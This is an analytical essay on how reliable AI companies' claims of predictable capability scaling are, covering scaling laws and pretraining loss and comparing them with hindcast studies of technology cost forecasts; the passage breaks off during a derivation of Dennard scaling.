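# How reliable are companies' claims that AI capability scaling is predictable?

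## What AI companies say is predictable

The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often describe their progress as predictable. They say that scaling, which means using more computing power and more data, produces a better model, by an amount that can be calculated beforehand. Experiments support this idea, and it now guides decisions about investment, regulation and safety. But "predictable" covers several different claims, and some have far better evidence than others, so the first step in checking such a statement is to identify which claim the speaker is making.

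### Training, loss and the straight line

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large amount of text and code. Post-training is everything after that, most importantly reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude's developer Anthropic, describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

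Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of $-\log p$ over all tokens in the text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it would be 2 in this example, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Writers mix up perplexity and log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports "perplexity" scores below 1 for OpenAI's models, which must be log-perplexities because perplexity cannot fall below 1.

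A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as a few hundred programming problems, with a scoring rule. A capability index combines results on many benchmarks into one number; the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is a common one. Unlike loss, benchmarks and indices are meant to measure downstream capability, meaning what a trained model can do on tasks people care about.

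A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates loss or score to size, data or compute. For loss, the AI researcher Lilian Weng sums up the finding simply: Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, writes that loss falls predictably along a power law as the model, the dataset and the compute grow. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, gives the basic form:

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

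Here $C$ is compute (or model size, or data), $L_{\infty}$ is a floor below which the loss never falls, and $\alpha$ sets how fast extra compute pays off. Subtract the floor, take logarithms, and the curve becomes a straight line:

$$\log(L(C) - L_{\infty}) = \log A - \alpha \log C$$

This is the line that company charts show. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step along an axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. The exponent is usually small. With $\alpha = 0.05$, for example, ten times the compute cuts the excess loss (the part above the floor) by about 11%, and a thousand times the compute cuts it by about 29%. The line looks steady even though each further 11% cut takes ten times as much compute as the last. The floor is estimated from the fit, not observed, and a wrong estimate bends the line. *From Approximation to Emergence* also warns that different experimental regimes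 can have different slopes, so the law is a local empirical model and not a universal theorem.

The systematic study of these curves in language models goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), whose first author was the same Jared Kaplan. The introduction refers to "precise power-law scalings for performance", where performance means loss. Much of the later confusion comes from readers, and sometimes executives, who take the word in its everyday sense.

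### Four claims of rising strength

1. **The loss claim.** A developer can forecast a large model's pretraining loss from smaller runs of the same recipe.
2. **The benchmark claim.** A developer can forecast benchmark scores from loss or compute.
3. **The trend claim.** A capability measure that has risen over calendar time will go on rising at a similar rate.
4. **The arrival claim.** A named real-world ability will exist by a named date.

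The best-known claim about predicting loss appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), under the heading "Predictable Scaling". OpenAI wrote that it could "reliably predict some aspects of the performance of GPT-4" from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. One of the two aspects was GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI predicted very closely.

OpenAI's other claim was a narrow forecast of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them, and registered its forecasts before training finished. Results for most groups were close to the forecast, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate, not the percentage that people quote from benchmark tables.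 It added that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". The report's section on these forecasts contains none for the simulated bar exam highlighted in the abstract, on which GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, around the 10th.

#### From loss to benchmarks

Loss is an average over every token in the test text, so two models with the same loss can differ on the few tokens that determine whether a program runs. Post-training can also change what a model does without changing the base model's loss. In figures from Kaplan's reply, tabulated by the Japanese news site oaoage in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a pretraining loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index called AECI. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores 137, so even a perfect loss forecast would have ranked it above o1, which scores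 higher on the index.

Loss is still informative about capability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov fitted the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models to their base models' loss and their release dates, which together accounted for 90% of the variation. But at a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the rate at which the best open models were improving overall. The fit therefore needs release date as well as loss, and scaling laws for loss don't cover release date. It also describes existing models rather than forecasting new ones.

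Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can help "forecast the strength of a model after its pretraining". His claim is about benchmark performance and covers models only before post-training.

#### From benchmarks to the calendar

A scaling law has compute on its horizontal axis. To get dates, one has to add a forecast of how fast compute will grow. Suppose it grows by a factor $g$ each year. Then the excess loss after $t$ years is

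$$L(t) - L_{\infty} = (L(0) - L_{\infty})\, g^{-\alpha t}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and compute growing fourfold a year, the excess loss falls by about 6.7% a year. If compute only doubles each year, the excess loss falls by about 3.4% a year. The scaling law holds exactly in both cases, but the yearly improvement is halved. Spending, chip supply and better training methods affect this yearly trend through compute growth, $g$, or through changes to the training recipe. The small runs that support a claim about loss contain no information about any of these factors.

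Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, combined several of these claims in his February 2025 essay "Three Observations". He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, that one can apparently spend arbitrary amounts and get "continuous and predictable gains", and that the scaling laws behind this are accurate over many orders of magnitude. The claim about scaling laws is a fair description of the evidence on loss. The claim about intelligence follows from that evidence only if "intelligence" means the negative logarithm of the excess loss, which by the equation above rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Altman gave no such definition, and few readers will have had it in mind. He also wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, which is a trend claim and needs support from price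 data.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as "becoming exponentially more powerful" without specifying a unit for measuring power.

Calendar trends can also accelerate. Ajeya Cotra and Jean-Stanislas Denain of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. A forecaster who had extended the 2022–2025 trend would have greatly underestimated this improvement.

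#### From a trend to a named ability

Anthropic researchers distinguished early between predicting a model's loss and predicting when specific capabilities will arrive. Their 2022 paper, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, describes models as combining predictable loss with "unpredictable specific capabilities, inputs, and outputs".

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, took a similar position four years later. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should track loss as a shared measure of progress. He forecast that "further transformative capabilities" will appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted at length in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He added, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and gave no date for them.

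Past drops in OpenAI's loss came with new skills. Stanciuc lists fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity, then results on open mathematical problems, but these were matched to the losses only after the fact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an objection from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. He slightly overstates this, since OpenAI did forecast performance on part of HumanEval from compute, but his objection looks right for abilities on the scale of Stanciuc's list.

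Companies do predict when AI will reach specific levels of ability. In recommendations to the White House in March 2025, Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI", with intellectual abilities to match Nobel laureates in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. No scaling law can produce this forecast by itself, because the forecast requires a trend, a judgement about which score corresponds to a laureate's work, and a guess that nothing else will get in the way.

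The four claims can also fail separately, and a weaker one can fail while a stronger one holds. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that nearly all the company's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning models. Capability therefore improved substantially while pretraining loss stayed nearly flat.

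### Who relies on these claims

Investors have the most money at stake in these claims. In the same 2025 essay, Altman argued that the economic value of steadily rising intelligence grows faster than exponentially, so he saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon. An investor who accepts this is betting that future models will have new abilities and that customers will pay for them. That is close to an arrival claim, but the experiments Altman invoked concern a model's loss. The Anthropic researchers of 2022 thought that predictability was driving rapid development, while what remained unpredictable made it hard to foresee the consequences of releasing a model.

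Governments need to know what a model will be able to do before it is widely used. A rule that takes effect at some level of compute or loss depends on the benchmark claim, because its drafters expect that level to correspond to a certain degree of danger. Anthropic offers its measurements partly to help governments better understand what happens inside the companies.

Safety planners face the same problem. Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, examined a simple version in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), which lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself named: loss is hard to compare across companies, it has no direct link to evaluations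 one can act on, it misses advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit because they think there is already enough reason to slow down, so the plan does not depend on knowing which abilities appear at which loss. Kaplan is more doubtful. In oaoage's summary, he argues that a company can shift its loss figure through its choice of training set-up and evaluation format, and that a cap would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Ivanov estimates that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress if the result for open models also holds for the leading companies, which he calls far from given.

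### What a testable claim must state

A claim about scaling is testable when a stranger could later decide whether it came true. That takes four things.

- **Measure.** Which loss, on which text, or which benchmark under which scoring rule. Details matter more than one might expect. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token and would make them look closer to any fixed limit. Kaplan's view, according to oaoage, is that one can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not the levels.
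- **Input.** What has to increase, by how much, and what stays the same. "The same recipe" is part of the claim.
- **Horizon.** A date, or a distance in compute beyond the largest model in the fit.
- **Error range.** An interval with a probability attached, so that a miss can count as a miss.

The statements quoted above do unevenly against this list:

| Statement | Measure | Input | Horizon | Error range |
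| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, loss of GPT-4 | Final loss on internal code | Training compute, same methods | End of the GPT-4 run | None; "high accuracy" afterwards |
| OpenAI, HumanEval | Average log pass rate by difficulty group | Training compute | End of the GPT-4 run | None |
| Altman, "Three Observations" | "Intelligence", no unit | Resources to train and run a model | None | None |
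| Pachocki | Unnamed "transformative capabilities" | Log-perplexity of about 0.68–0.7 | No date | A window for the input only |
| Kaplan | "Strength" after pretraining | Pretraining loss | None | None |

This is a hard standard to apply to a sentence in an essay, and Kaplan, for one, was not offering a forecast. But even OpenAI's loss forecast, the best specified of the five, did not state an interval. A version that met all four conditions might read: "There is a 90% probability that our next model, trained by the same method as our current one but with 100 times the compute, will finish with a loss between 0.78 and 0.82 on this fixed dataset." These numbers are invented, but any company that fits scaling laws to its own training runs could fill in real ones. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register performance predictions across various capabilities before large training runs began,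 and that it hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

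## Base rates from forecasts of other technologies

Claims that an AI capability will keep rising at its past rate often rely on an analogy with older technologies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes how Epoch AI and METR extrapolate trends in compute, benchmark scores and task length. In support of these methods, it says that similar ones have worked reasonably well elsewhere, and gives Moore's law as an example. But Moore's law is the most famous success in technology forecasting, and a single success is little evidence of how often such forecasts succeed. A fairer comparison would apply one forecasting rule to many technologies and measure the errors. This would give a base rate, meaning how often forecasts of the same kind have been right, or how close they came.

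Precise old forecasts are scarce, so researchers usually make their own by hindcasting. They pick a past year, hide all later data, fit a simple rule to the earlier data and compare its forecasts with what happened. They repeat this for every possible starting year and horizon. Hindcasting is a much harder test than fitting a curve to the whole record, because a curve with enough free parameters will fit any past data.

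### Moore's law and Wright's law

Most of this work uses two rules. Gordon Moore, later the chief executive of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular pace. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for the general statement that a technology's unit cost $c$ falls exponentially with time:

$$c(t) = c_0\, e^{\mu t}$$

The drift $\mu$ is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost, so a drift of −0.10 means that cost falls by roughly 10% a year.

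Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft costs. It ties cost to cumulative production $Q$, the number of units ever made:

$$c = B\,Q^{-w}$$

Each doubling of $Q$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-w}$, so cost falls by a fixed fraction per doubling. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things.

The first rule treats progress as a matter of time, and the second as a matter of effort. They would give a government very different advice about whether to subsidise solar panels. In most historical data, though, nobody can tell them apart. If cumulative production grows exponentially, $Q = Q_0 e^{rt}$, then substituting it into Wright's law gives

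$$c(t) = B\,Q_0^{-w}\, e^{-wrt}$$

which is Moore's law with $\mu = -wr$. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and the numbers bear it out. For solar modules, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated $w$ at 0.38 (a 23% fall in cost per doubling) and the growth of cumulative production at 0.318 a year in log terms. The product is 0.121, and the measured decline in cost was also 0.121 a year.

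Booms and slumps in production do little to distinguish the two laws, because cumulative production smooths out those swings. An approximation derived by Lafond and colleagues implies that when production grows by 10% a year, the variance of growth in cumulative production is only about 5% of the variance of growth in yearly production.

Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when growth in production changes permanently. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036 if they kept growing at their present rate, so growth has to slow. With slower growth, Moore's law gives a median forecast of about $8 per megawatt-hour for solar electricity in 2050, and Wright's law gives $12 to $15. They say it is an open question which law will forecast better in such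 conditions. They cite a study of production in the Second World War, when demand rose for reasons unrelated to cost. The study found evidence that stimulating demand lowers prices, as Wright's law implies, but a simple exponential trend had about the same predictive power as Wright's law.

In AI, a scaling law resembles Wright's law because it relates results to an input, while a chart of scores by release date resembles Moore's law. Both give the same forecast as long as training compute grows at a steady exponential rate, so their track records can't show which is right unless that rate changes. Scaling laws for pretraining loss have stronger evidence behind them than Wright's law ever did, because developers can vary compute in an experiment and hold the rest of the recipe fixed. Most trends in capability over calendar time lack such experimental support.

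### What the hindcasts found

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly cost and production data for 62 technologies, including transistors and beer, covering 10 to 39 years each. They tested six formulas for predicting cost, including Moore's law, Wright's law and a rule that uses only the current year's output. For each technology and starting year, they fitted each formula to the earlier data by ordinary regression and used it to forecast costs in later years. They measured each forecast's error as the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs.

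Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two laws fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the comparison. Among the remaining formulas, errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

They report that errors grow "at a typical rate of 2.5% per year", but this headline figure is easy to misread because it applies to the square root of the logarithmic error. Their solar forecast is easier to interpret. Using data through 2009, they expected electricity from household solar panels to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 (range 3 to 12 cents) and 2 cents in 2030 (range 0.4 to 11 cents). The expected error was therefore a factor of two after 11 years and about five after 21. These ranges show the typical size of an error, not a 95% interval, so larger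 errors should be fairly common.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested whether a forecaster can know in advance how wrong a forecast is likely to be. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each forecast, they fitted Moore's law to only the latest five yearly changes. They made every forecast the data allowed, 8,212 in all, of which 6,391 looked no more than 20 years ahead. They then divided each error by the size predicted by a single formula, derived below. After they tuned one parameter, the scaled errors followed roughly the same distribution for technologies as different as milk and computer memory. Many forecasts were far off, as expected with so little data behind each, but the errors were about as large as the formula implied.

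Some of Farmer and Lafond's series contain trend breaks, which they left in, so the measured errors include the effects of those breaks. Such breaks can occur even when the data fit a law closely. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space launch costs, reports an almost perfect fit to Wright's law and also a break toward faster progress around 2010.

Lafond and colleagues repeated the exercise for Wright's law with 51 products and technologies. They used the true future production figures, a large advantage that no real forecaster would have. Even so, the errors were only slightly smaller than those of Moore's law, and the two laws usually missed in the same direction. A forecaster who also had to predict production might well lose that small gain in accuracy. Similarly, an AI forecast of what will happen if compute grows tenfold will appear more reliable than a forecast for a particular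 date, because the forecaster doesn't have to predict how much compute will be available.

These three studies are closer to one test than to three, because Farmer co-wrote them all and they draw mostly on the same data, the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. Later work, such as *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, often cites validation on "more than 50 technologies", but these are probably mostly the same technologies.

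### Models against experts

A company's forecast of its own technology is an expert judgement, so it matters how well experts forecast compared with simple rules. Jing Meng and three colleagues tested this in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), using cost forecasts for six energy technologies: nuclear power, onshore and offshore wind, solar modules, and two kinds of electrolyser, which make hydrogen from water. Some forecasts were probability ranges that specialists gave in structured surveys. Others came from four versions of Moore's and Wright's laws, fitted only to data from before the forecast date. Meng and colleagues compared both kinds with the costs observed in 2019, at most ten years after the forecasts.

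The simple rules did better than the experts. According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by the climate research centre CMCC, the rules' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges were much more likely to contain the observed cost, and their medians were closer for five of the six technologies. When Meng and colleagues later forecast 2030 costs for ten technologies, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, so they were more confident despite their worse record.

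Six related technologies over one decade are a small sample, and Meng and colleagues warn against generalising. For five of the six, both the trend forecasts and the experts underestimated progress, predicting higher costs than occurred. Meng and colleagues attribute this to changes across the whole energy sector, driven by policy and markets. If they are right, the five errors share a cause and are weaker evidence of a general bias than five independent errors would be. Farmer and Lafond found that at horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Neither result justifies assuming that trend forecasts are generally too optimistic or too cautious.

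Vested interest and herding can also bias experts' forecasts, according to Farmer and Lafond, who note that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. It may work better to ask experts about the technology itself than to ask them for a forecast. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's design is and how much customising it needs, and then estimated its rate of cost reduction from the answers. For three technologies with a known history, the resulting ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs. Similarly, an AI developer's engineers could be asked how much of the next model's training recipe is new, which they know, rather than what the model will be able to do.

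### Error bars from a random walk

The formula behind the Farmer and Lafond result is short enough to derive here, and anyone with a few years of data can use it. Let $y_t$ be the natural logarithm of the measure in year $t$. The model is a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Each year the measure changes by the drift $\mu$ plus a random shock $n_t$, which has mean zero and standard deviation $K$, the yearly volatility. Shocks are permanent because each year starts from where the last one ended. An ordinary trend line fitted by regression instead assumes that the measure returns to the line after a bad year. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecast better on average, especially at short horizons.

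A forecaster who has seen $m$ yearly changes estimates the drift as their average:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{y_t - y_{t-m}}{m}$$

Only the first and last points matter, because the values between them cancel out. Whoever chooses a chart's starting year therefore has considerable influence over the forecast.

The forecast for $\tau$ years ahead is $y_t + \hat\mu\tau$. Subtracting it from the true outcome leaves two errors:

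$$\mathcal{E} = \tau(\mu - \hat\mu) + \sum_{i=t+1}^{t+\tau} n_i$$

The sum contains the $\tau$ shocks still to come. They are independent, each with variance $K^2$, so together they contribute $K^2\tau$. A forecaster who knew the true drift exactly would still face this part. The other part comes from mistaking past luck for trend. An average of $m$ shocks has variance $K^2/m$, and the forecast multiplies the error in the slope by $\tau$, which multiplies its variance by $\tau^2$. Past and future shocks are independent of each other, so the two variances add:

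$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathcal{E}) = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the history. At shorter horizons, future shocks contribute more, and the range (in log units) widens roughly with the square root of time. At longer horizons, the error in the slope contributes more, and the range widens in proportion to time.

#### A worked example

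If $K = 0.5$, a typical yearly shock multiplies or divides the measure by about 1.65. With five yearly changes and a two-year horizon, the variance is $0.25 \times (2 + 4/5) = 0.7$ and the standard deviation is 0.84. For a normal distribution, the 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, which is 1.64 in log units. Since $e^{1.64}$ is about 5, the outcome should fall between one fifth of the central forecast and five times it.

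That assumes $K$ is known. In practice the forecaster estimates it from the same five changes, and five values are too few to estimate a spread precisely. Student's t-distribution accounts for this. With $m - 1 = 4$ degrees of freedom, it replaces 1.96 with 2.78, and the range widens to a factor of about 10 each way.

Suppose the measure has doubled every year, so the central forecast is a fourfold rise in two years. The normal range runs from 0.8 to about 20 times today's level, and the Student range from 0.4 to about 40 times. The next table gives the factor by which each range extends above and below the central forecast at other horizons, all with $K = 0.5$.

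| Years ahead | 5 yearly changes, $K$ known | 5 yearly changes, $K$ estimated | 20 yearly changes, $K$ estimated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 10 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 21 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 22 | 81 | 14 |
| 10 | 210 | 2,000 | 58 |

A forecast that could be off by a factor of 2,000 in either direction is useless. With volatility this high, five years of data can't support a forecast for the next ten.

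Measuring more often helps only by improving the estimate of $K$. With monthly data, each shock has a twelfth of the variance, but there are twelve times as many shocks in both the history and the horizon, so the formula gives exactly the same variance as before. With 60 monthly changes, the better estimate of $K$ shrinks the Student range at two years back to a factor of about 5. Only a longer history narrows it much further.

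#### Shocks that come in runs

So far the shocks have been independent. In the data a good year tends to be followed by another good one, which makes errors accumulate faster. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock carry over into the next year:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$$

Here $v_t$ is the new shock and $\theta$ the share that carries over. If the forecaster goes on using the simple forecast, the variance becomes approximately

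$$K^2\,\frac{(1+\theta)^2 A - 2\theta\,(1 + A/m)}{1+\theta^2}$$

where $A$ is the factor $\tau + \tau^2/m$ from the simple formula. For long horizons and long histories the subtracted term matters little, and the result is close to the old variance multiplied by $(1+\theta)^2/(1+\theta^2)$, which Lafond and colleagues recommend as a shortcut.

The right value of $\theta$ is uncertain. Direct estimates from the cost series averaged about 0.25, but matching the size of the errors that Farmer and Lafond observed required 0.63. Without the correction, the expected squared errors were too small by about half. The gap between 0.25 and 0.63 suggests that the parameter also compensates for other faults in the model, perhaps including changes in the drift. With $\theta = 0.63$, the shortcut widens a long-range forecast by 38% in log units. In the two-year example, the full formula widens it by 18%,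 so the factors of 5 and 10 become about 7 and 16. The formula is only approximate with so few data points, and Farmer and Lafond relied on simulations when they tested it with $m = 5$.

They also used it to forecast future solar module prices. With 33 yearly price changes, a drift of −0.10 and $K = 0.15$, they put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. By the same formula, the median price for 2030 is 18% of the 2013 price, and the 95% range runs from about 2% to 140%. Even for this long and famously steady trend, the range extends by a factor of more than seven on each side of the median. The forecast has held up well so far. A module cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, so the trend implied about $0.30 for 2023, and Baumgärtner and Farmer give a typical figure of $0.26 (before adjusting for inflation between the two sets of prices). They also report that the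 method's forecasts for renewables have typically fallen within their 95% ranges.

### How well the record transfers to AI

The samples in these studies favor technologies that succeeded. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures for a product whose function had stayed the same, so a technology that failed early could not qualify. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because they showed no clear improvement, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. They judged improvement on the full record, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. Their results therefore describe trends that turned out to be real, and the errors for a newly announced trend are probably larger. Farmer and Lafond checked that their results survive the random removal of half the technologies, but this test can't detect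 a bias that all the remaining series share. They argue for a correction in the opposite direction, because cleaner data should make forecasts more accurate. Cleaner data would reduce measurement noise, but it would not add the missing failures to the sample.

The sample also contains few technologies that improve as fast as AI. A large part of it is chemicals from a 1972 book, most of which became 2% to 12% cheaper each year. The log cost fell by more than 0.3 a year in only five of the 53 series: laser diodes, computer memory, transistors, hard drives and DNA sequencing. Their volatilities ranged from 0.24 to 0.83. Volatility rises with the speed of improvement, and Farmer and Lafond's two fits of this relationship match $K = 0.5$ to a technology that improves by a factor of 1.9 to 2.7 a year. The worked example is therefore a reasonable first guess for a fast AI trend.

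Some AI trends are well outside the range of the sample. Sam Altman's claim that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months is the most similar to the hindcast data, because it concerns the price of something roughly fixed. But a tenfold fall is a drift of −2.3 a year, compared with −0.84 for DNA sequencing, the fastest series in the set. At that rate, the two fits give volatilities of about 0.9 and 1.8, but neither estimate is very reliable so far outside the data.

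#### From cost to capability

Most claims about AI concern capability rather than cost, and there is less evidence on how well capability can be forecast. Farmer and Lafond studied only unit cost because it was available and comparable across technologies. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, review 25 studies of trend extrapolation, a few of which forecast performance. In one, Sood and colleagues took 25 technologies from six markets, such as computer memory, monitors and lighting, and forecast the feature that mattered most to customers over the last five years of data. A "step and wait" model, in which performance jumps and then stays flat for a while, beat Moore's law and several S-shaped curves. Sood and colleagues designed the winning model themselves, so the result calls for some caution. Still, it fits AI products, which arrive in separate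 releases, and a model with smooth yearly shocks would describe such a series poorly at short horizons.

Some evidence also favours a simple exponential. Coccia (2019), in *Technological Parasitism*, quotes a study by Magee and colleagues that used performance records set by many different designs in 28 technical domains. Moore's law looked "more fundamental" than Wright's in that study. AI charts usually plot records too. Records can't fall, though, so the part of the random walk's range below today's level in the worked example should be read as no progress.

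Forecasting a capability also requires choosing a measure to stand in for it, and that choice can determine the forecast. Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021), in *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, measured progress in space exploration by how long spacecraft last. Lifespans doubled every 7 years over the whole record, but only every 17 years for NASA missions since the early 1990s. They point out that a microprocessor's clock frequency, once a natural measure of computer progress, stopped rising while other measures of the same chips continued to improve. Someone who had extrapolated its earlier growth would have been wrong about clock frequency and might also have misjudged the progress of computers overall.

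Units for measuring AI capability are less stable than the kilowatt-hour, which is the same in every country and decade. METR's time horizon comes closer to a physical unit than most AI measures do. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability. For example, GPT-4 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take humans 4 minutes. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which reanalyses METR's data with other statistical models, notes that the measure is linked to the suite of tasks used, and a different suite could give a different trend.

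#### Short series and worn-out tests

Nagy and colleagues' ten-year rule would exclude almost every AI series. The first systematic paper on scaling laws for language models appeared in 2020, so a yearly series that starts then contains about six changes. The hindcasts used a similar number ($m = 5$), so the method has at least been tested on histories of about this length. Farmer and Lafond found that longer histories gave better forecasts, up to the 16 years they could test well, but AI forecasters don't have longer histories to use.

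A benchmark score can't pass 100%, so a test on which models improve quickly soon stops measuring their progress, and researchers replace it with a harder one. A long AI trend therefore usually combines different tests, and someone has to judge how scores on each new test compare with scores on the old one. Farmer and Lafond call the search for unchanging units a ubiquitous problem in technology forecasting. Their own data include television sets, which improved greatly in quality while the unit remained "one television", so the falling price per set understates the progress. With AI, the direction of the error is unclear, because the makers of each new test choose what it covers after seeing what current models can and can't do. Capability indices use overlapping benchmarks to address this, but checking whether forecasts of those indices have held up requires hindcasts on the AI data.

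METR's own extrapolation shows how much a forecast's range depends on which errors it includes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) projected that AI would reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, around mid-2029, with an 80% range about two years wide. The range came from 10,000 random perturbations of the existing data, so it reflects uncertainty about past measurements and the fitted slope but not new shocks between 2025 and 2029. METR warned separately that the trend might change, because automating AI research would likely speed it up and limits on compute would likely slow it.

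A random walk gives a wider range. If the time horizon doubles every eight months, with $K = 0.5$ and five yearly changes as before, the standard deviation over the 4.3 years to mid-2029 is 1.4 in log units. Dividing by the yearly growth converts this to years, and the 80% range for the arrival date is then about three and a half years wide, or about four with Student's t. The exact width is not reliable, because the value of $K$ comes from other technologies and not from METR's data. But allowing for future shocks of that size roughly doubles the range and makes both earlier and later dates more likely.

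## Why some technology trends held and others broke

Hindcasts show how far trend forecasts usually miss, but not why a particular trend breaks. Individual cases are better for that. The most useful is a pair of forecasts that the chipmaker Intel published in 2001 for the same future chip. One came true early and the other failed badly.

### Two forecasts for one chip

At a chip design conference in February 2001, Patrick Gelsinger of Intel forecast that the microprocessor of 2010 would have one billion transistors and a clock speed of 20 to 30 gigahertz (GHz), or 20 to 30 billion steps a second (Gelsinger, 2001, *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*). Both figures extended existing trends. The number of transistors on Intel's leading processors had doubled about every two years since the company's first one, and clock speed had risen 50-fold in a decade.

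The transistor forecast was too low. In February 2010, Intel introduced a server processor with two billion transistors (Intel, 2010) and, according to its specifications, a maximum clock speed of 1.87 GHz. Desktop chips were faster, but their clock speeds had stopped rising. Sperling (2014), in *Are Processors Running Out Of Steam?*, noted that Intel's desktop chips ran at 3.6 GHz in 2004 and at 3.5 GHz, with a boost to 3.9 GHz, ten years later. Gelsinger's clock forecast was five to eight times too high compared with those chips.

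Others made the same mistake. The semiconductor industry's shared 2001 roadmap forecast clock speeds of 11.5 GHz for 2010 and 28.8 GHz for 2016, even though it assumed slower growth than in the past (Kahng, 2002, *ITRS-2001 Overview*). In August 2001, another Intel executive said the Pentium 4 design should reach 10 GHz (Grevstad, 2001, *Intel Demos 3.5GHz Pentium 4*). By October 2004, Intel had reportedly dropped its plans for a 4 GHz Pentium (Silicon Semiconductor, 2004, *Intel stops the clock race*).

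#### What ran out

Both trends depended on shrinking transistors. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out what happens when engineers divide every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor $\kappa$. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives 1.4 as the typical value for one generation of chips. The same area then holds $\kappa^2$ times as many gates (the switches that do the computing). Each gate switches $\kappa$ times faster and uses $\kappa^3$ times less energy per switch. The heat from each square millimetre is the product of the three:

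$$\kappa^2 \times \kappa \times \frac{1}{\kappa^3} = 1$$

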